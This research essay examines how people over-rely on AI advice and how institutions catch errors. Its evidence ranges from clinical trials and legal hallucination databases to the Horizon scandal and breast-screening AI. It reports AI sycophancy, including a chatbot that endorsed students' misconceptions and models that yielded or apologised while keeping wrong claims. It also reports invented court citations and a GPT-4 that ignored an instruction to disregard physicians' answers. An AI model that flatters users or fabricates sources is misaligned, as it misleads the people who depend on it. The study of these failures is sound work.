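Explanations often make people accept more of an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, and other research in which people understood the AI better but did not change how they relied on it. In medicine, *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this. It also describes a study in which explanations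 made physicians agree with more of the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

Explanations might weaken the protection expertise gives against wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without explaining it, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. When the AI added written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Some people would have been wrong without the AI, but those who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.

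People may also need feedback to learn which explanations to believe, as the reanalysis of human–AI experiments described earlier suggests.

### Who answers first

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion after seeing the summary. Reading the reviews first would protect a shopper from a misleading summary but also stop her from learning much from a good one.

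*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Some saw the AI's analysis first. Others wrote their own answers first, using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could then revise.

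| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between seeing the AI first and seeing it second could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect differences much below ten points. But physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient.

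The AI scored higher on its own than physicians did without it, so physicians who leaned towards its answers would usually improve. With a weaker system, the same tendency could make them worse, so this result doesn't mean that hospitals should always let the AI go first. The researchers planted no errors and did not report RAIR or RSR, so the trial can't show which order made physicians better at rejecting wrong advice. When physicians answered first, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

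The AI may also have given worse second opinions because it had seen the physician's answers. It listed all of the physician's diagnoses far more often when it answered second. It also listed all of her recommended next steps in 52% of the sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 24% when it answered first. The researchers had told it to disregard her answers, but it did not always do so.

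A better design might have the physician answer first but hide her answer from the AI until it had produced its own. Then neither could influence the other's first answer, so a disagreement would be more informative. The physician would still have to decide which answer to trust, and she might begin by telling the AI that she thought it was wrong.

### When users disagree with the AI

People often test a doctor's confidence by questioning her diagnosis. If she considers the objection and stands by the diagnosis, they have more reason to believe her. The same test works on a chatbot only if it is more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one.

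Suppose three chatbots are each right 90% of the time, and a user tells each one that its answer is wrong.

| Chatbot | Keeps a right answer | Keeps a wrong answer | Chance the answer was right if it stands firm | Chance the answer was right if it backs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the merits | 95% | 30% | 97% | 39% |
| Yields too easily | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Hardly ever yields | 99% | 99% | 90% | 90% |

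The user learns a lot by challenging the first chatbot but nothing by challenging the other two. If she believes the second chatbot's retractions, she will abandon half of its right answers. She will also become more confident in the third's mistakes if she assumes it reconsidered its answers before sticking to them.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, asked 14 models questions about subjects such as health, law and history, then challenged their answers. For example, they told a model that its answer was completely false or that it was not qualified to give advice. Another LLM classified the 32,340 replies.

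The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. The share dropped ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model, but more capable models were not consistently firmer. About 96% of first answers to factual questions were right, so a model that gave way on one was usually abandoning a right answer without new evidence.

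However, GPT-5.2's firmness isn't necessarily a good sign, because the experiment had too few wrong first answers to show much about whether a model would also defend its mistakes. A user needs to know both how often a model defends right answers and how often it defends wrong ones, as in the table.

Politeness can also mislead users. The models apologized, praised the user or otherwise sided with them in 85% of replies. A third of all replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the model kept its original claim. Alnasser and colleagues warn that users may mistake an apology for a correction and accept the unchanged answer.

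Sycophancy is an LLM's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students with little experience of machine learning used two chatbots to find faults in computer models. One chatbot endorsed their misconceptions and the other corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, followed more unhelpful advice and did worse on the task. But they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. If other users also miss the difference, we can't expect them to avoid sycophantic chatbots by trying several and choosing the best.

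### Training and feedback

Training can teach people to ask better questions. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15. Some had attended a two-hour workshop on how LLMs work and fail, and two days later all of them solved science problems with a chatbot. For each problem, the researchers suggested a prompt that was either good or missing important information.

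Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. They accepted nearly as many of the good prompts (74.4%, compared with 79.2%). After using a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were right, and their final answers were slightly better.

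Encouragingly, the workshop seems to have made pupils more selective, not just more suspicious. It reduced acceptance of poor prompts more than good ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test.

Training people to avoid sycophantic answers has been less successful. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving an emergency, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and then revised them. People who began with worse rankings got worse advice. Some participants then learned to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts and to ask the AI for criticism and evidence, while others learned general prompting skills.

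After the first kind of training, the AI was less likely to put a participant's wrong choices in exactly the same positions. But it repeated just as many of those choices overall, and participants' final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. These preliminary results, from a small experiment with an older model, suggest that users can't fully correct for sycophancy by changing their prompts.

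There is less evidence on professionals. Neither the trial of physicians trained to use AI in Pakistan nor the study of judges showed that training made people better at rejecting wrong answers while still accepting right ones.

Pay and feedback did make deference follow accuracy in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. A course can teach a doctor that AI makes mistakes, but feedback could show her which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong and when she was wrong to overrule it. To give her that feedback, a hospital would have to record what she and the AI each first advised and find out whether they were right.

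## Can institutions still find and correct errors?

Feedback can improve people's use of AI only if somebody finds the mistakes. Hospitals send scans to a second radiologist, courts let losing parties appeal, and newspapers print corrections when readers complain, so none of them depends on every doctor, judge or reporter being right. Some researchers think AI's main danger is that it weakens these checks. They worry less about how much any one person trusts an AI system than about whether the people who are supposed to check one another all rely on the same one.

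### When a second reader stops being independent

Suppose two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers, and the second reads the scans without knowing the first's conclusions. If their misses are unrelated, the second overlooks a tenth of the cancers the first missed, so together they miss 1%. Now suppose an AI system that also misses 10% replaces the first radiologist, and the second sees its conclusions and accepts 60% of its misses. Together they miss 6% of cancers, even though the AI is as accurate as the radiologist it replaced.

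| Cancers the first reader misses | Share of those the colleague also misses | Cancers both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% (independent) | 1% |
| 10% | 60% | 6% |
| 5% | 60% | 3% |
| 1.5% | 60% | 0.9% |

The 60% figure is hypothetical but plausible. In the lung pathology trial described earlier, pathologists' final answers matched 78% of the AI's wrong answers, mostly because the pathologists would have made the same mistakes alone.

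The last row supports the view that people should defer to the more accurate source. If the AI misses few enough cancers, it hardly matters that the colleague rarely catches the ones it misses. But for the pair to do as well as two independent readers, the AI would have to miss fewer than 1.7% of cancers, a sixth as many as the radiologist misses.

A second AI system may not check the first as independently as a human colleague would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 LLMs' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

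Unlike the 60% in the table, this figure is the share of joint failures in which the models give the same wrong answer, so their answers give no sign of an error. Some of that agreement probably comes from tempting wrong answers that would fool people too.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote among 15 models was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

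### Many organisations, one algorithm

The same problem can arise between organisations. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

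Suppose one candidate in a large pool is outstanding. Each firm's staff independently rank her first 50% of the time, and the algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time. Any ranking that doesn't put her first puts her too low for either firm to hire her. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 37.5% | 32.5% |
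| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. The chance that one of them hires her is then 70%. If both used their own staff, the chance would be 75%, because the firm that chose second would have a fresh chance of spotting her. When both use the algorithm and it overlooks her, the second firm takes the next name on the same list. The best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its own staff, which raises the chance to 85%.

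Later work suggests the harm is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how bad the outcome can get in a similar hiring market and concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared algorithm can match or beat separate ones if it combines many independent estimates. In its simulations, this kind of shared algorithm did best, separate algorithms were a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst.

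Individuals could still suffer. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen LLM to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' choices had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, since all the firms were filling the same job.

A patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital will learn less from it if both hospitals use the same AI system. Diagnosis differs from hiring, though, because hospitals don't compete with each other for a single right answer.

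### Human oversight on paper

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to review the results. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents of this kind and concluded that most research suggests people can't review the results reliably. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green argues that requiring ineffective review makes a faulty algorithm look safe and shifts the blame from the officials who chose it to the employee who failed to catch its mistake.

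Green's examples include a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence in question because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it raises the concerns the judge's discretion was supposed to settle.

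Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human review improves decisions, and obtain public approval before using it.

Green wrote before ChatGPT, and the evidence on human review is now more mixed. The endoscopists described earlier, for example, weighed AI advice well. But because results vary so much between tasks, there is a stronger case for testing human review before relying on it.

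### Invented citations in court

Courts have a check that most hospitals lack, because each side in a lawsuit has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Many more people have since filed invented citations.

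Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions involving such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, nearly five times the 486 that Cronkite News (2025) reported in October 2025. But the number of cases he logs each quarter has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

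In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found no such steady improvement in free chatbots. They gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, got 6.57% of its citations wrong in this way, a significantly higher rate than earlier models. Both findings could be right if many lawyers have moved to tools that search legal databases. Some judges may also have stopped writing about a problem that no longer surprises them.

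Opposing lawyers often find the cases that AI invents, and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyer found six non-existent cases in the defendant's brief. The defendant's lawyer called them citation or formatting errors and then cited more, and the appeal papers eventually contained 23 non-existent cases.

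Opposing lawyers don't always check each other's citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes another appeal, in which the judges noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases while preparing for the hearing. One judge asked the other side's lawyer why the errors had not come up before.

In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a federal case in Mississippi, both sides filed invented citations, according to Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court*. On each side, out-of-state lawyers had prepared the filing and a local lawyer had signed off on it. The lawyers failed to check their own side's work, which left only the judge to find the errors.

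Judges can also miss AI errors. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, reports that a trial court in Georgia issued an order in favour of someone who had apparently relied on fake cases. The appeal worked as it should in this case, and a higher court threw out the order.

Most people who file invented citations have no lawyer. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in the UK. He provisionally attributes 64% to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. If neither side has a lawyer, the judge may be the only person able to check the citations.

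Nobody knows how many invented citations go unnoticed. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* estimates that there is one documented incident for every 41,000 US cases filed since the start of 2023, but that includes only the incidents somebody caught. Invented cases, like the invented books in the *Chicago Sun-Times*, are at least easy to check.

A false description of a real case is harder to spot than an invented case. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. To correct it, he removed the quotation marks but left in the inaccurate account of the cases. The falling count of invented citations, like the small drop in appeals in Pakistan, could therefore mean either that there are fewer errors or that people are noticing fewer of them.

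### Two withdrawn orders

In 2025, lawyers also caught errors in rulings by two federal judges. On 30 June, Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a lawsuit over the drug company CorMedix's statements to investors. On 22 July, the defendants' lawyers wrote to him that the opinion attributed statements to their clients that the clients had not made, included quotations that did not appear in the rulings it cited, and described motions as denied when courts had granted them. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and issued a new one on 19 August, according to a letter from Grassley (2025), who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee.

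On 20 July, Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The state's lawyers pointed out that his order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted the law and mentioned four people who didn't appear in it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it.

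Judge Neals (2025) later wrote that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. Judge Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said their staff normally reviewed every draft several times, but that in each case someone had published an early draft by mistake before those reviews.

If these accounts are right, the internal checks failed in both cases because staff skipped them, not because reviewers deferred to AI. The outside check worked, but under favourable conditions. The lawyers knew their clients' statements and the parties to their case, and had a strong reason to read the rulings closely.

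Neals had already told his staff not to use generative AI for research or drafting, but this did not prevent the error, and he has now put the ban in writing. Wingate instead requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and staff attach printed copies of the cases each draft cites. This seems better because it could catch errors made by either a person or an AI system. Some judges also think bans give up too many of AI's benefits. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), Judge Xavier Rodriguez says AI could have cut the work on one long ruling from ten months to two, including the time to check it.

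Both judges removed the faulty rulings from public view so that nobody would rely on them. Grassley asked them to restore the originals. Wingate refused, although a copy survives as an exhibit in the case. Removing a bad ruling protects people who might cite it but makes it harder for outsiders to learn what kinds of AI errors get past a court.

### When courts presume that the computer is right

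Anyone can look up a published ruling, but sometimes only one side can examine the computer system that produced the evidence. In 1999, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu that used no AI. When Horizon showed money missing from a local branch, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster who ran the branch of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon's figures. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in the system could create false shortfalls.

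The law in England and Wales made these errors harder to expose. Until Parliament changed the rule in 1999, prosecutors who used computer evidence had to show that the computer was working properly. Afterwards, courts presumed it was working properly unless the defence produced evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster could hardly do that without access to Horizon's records of known faults, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. Many sub-postmasters also said the Post Office had told them nobody else was having problems. Hundreds of people had noticed something was wrong, but each appeared to be an isolated case.

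Parliament passed a law in 2024 overturning many of the convictions. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. Some lawyers and computer scientists have proposed that anyone who relies on a computer's output in court should first have to disclose the system's known faults.

Horizon shows what can happen when an institution defers to a machine and makes the people it accuses prove the machine wrong. Universities put a similar burden on students they accused because of AI-writing detectors. AI could make that burden heavier, since even its developers often can't explain a particular output. But the Post Office's conduct also caused much of the harm, so a better rule of evidence might not have prevented all of it.

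### Removing a human check safely

Some errors become visible only when somebody compares results across many patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez recounts that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse or doctor who saw one alert at a time could not have worked out these rates.

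The Swedish breast screening trial MASAI shows that a hospital can safely remove a human check if it tracks the results. In the trial's AI group, an AI system scored each scan for risk. The usual two radiologists read the highest-risk scans, and one radiologist read the rest. This cut the number of readings by 44%.

The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so a large increase is unlikely, but the trial does not establish a decrease. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers in the AI group, compared with 73.8% in the standard group.

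The trial did not measure deaths, so it doesn't show that the extra detection saved lives. Radiologists in the AI group found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped some women, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis either.

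Still, the trial addresses the worry about lost checks better than an experiment with planted errors could. A lone radiologist might have looked less carefully at scans the AI had scored as low risk, and any cancers missed as a result would have appeared in the count of interval cancers. The trial tested one AI system in one country, so a hospital with a different system would need its own count.

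### Loss of skill

A person can act as a check on AI only if she can still do the work herself. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland who had begun using AI to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared only colonoscopies performed without AI. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

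The drop of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 and remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences, but Sánchez calls it only an early signal. Nobody assigned endoscopists or patients at random. Something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the season or the mix of patients. Patients examined without AI after the centres introduced it may also have differed from those examined before. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would last.

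Later research has not settled the matter. Sánchez's search of four databases, last updated in August 2026, found no other study that directly measured whether doctors had lost skill. The students in Turkey did worse in exams after practising with a chatbot, but this is weak evidence about doctors, because the students were failing to learn a skill rather than losing one.

Even if the Polish result is right, patients may be better off overall. In two randomised trials, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. Suppose that share rises by nine percentage points when doctors use AI and falls by six when they then work without it. A clinic would then find adenomas in more patients than before if it used AI in more than 40% of its colonoscopies. This assumes that losing skill doesn't also make doctors find fewer adenomas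 with AI.

A doctor who has lost skill is less likely to notice when the AI misses something, and she will struggle if the system fails. A clinic could monitor for skill loss by having each endoscopist work without AI on randomly chosen days and comparing detection rates over several years.

### AI as a check on people

AI can also catch human errors. In the colonoscopy trials, for example, an endoscopist working alone would probably have missed many of the extra adenomas found with AI.

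Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could check legal citations. They planted errors in excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and added some examples written by LLMs. Their best system, GPT-5 with access to legal databases and the web, caught every non-existent case. It caught 84% of misrepresented cases and 83% of misquotations, but only 18% of wrong page references, largely because free databases often leave out official page numbers. It also found more than ten mistakes that nobody had planted, such as a case cited to volume 216 of a law report instead of 276. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could screen filings this way.

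These percentages, from *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), don't show how often the system flags a correct citation. That matters because errors are far rarer in real filings than in the paper's dataset, where about a quarter of the citations were wrong.

Whether AI improves on the existing checks depends on what it replaces. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10% of errors, and an AI system that independently misses 10% then checks her work. If she accepts all its valid corrections, together they miss only 1%. Even if she becomes careless because she knows the AI will check, and misses 30%, together they miss 3%, still far less than she missed alone. But if the AI replaced a colleague who also independently missed 10%, the same carelessness would triple the share of missed errors from 1% to 3%. A court where nobody checks citations therefore has much to gain from an AI checker, while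 a hospital that already has two independent readers could miss more errors if it replaced one of them with AI.
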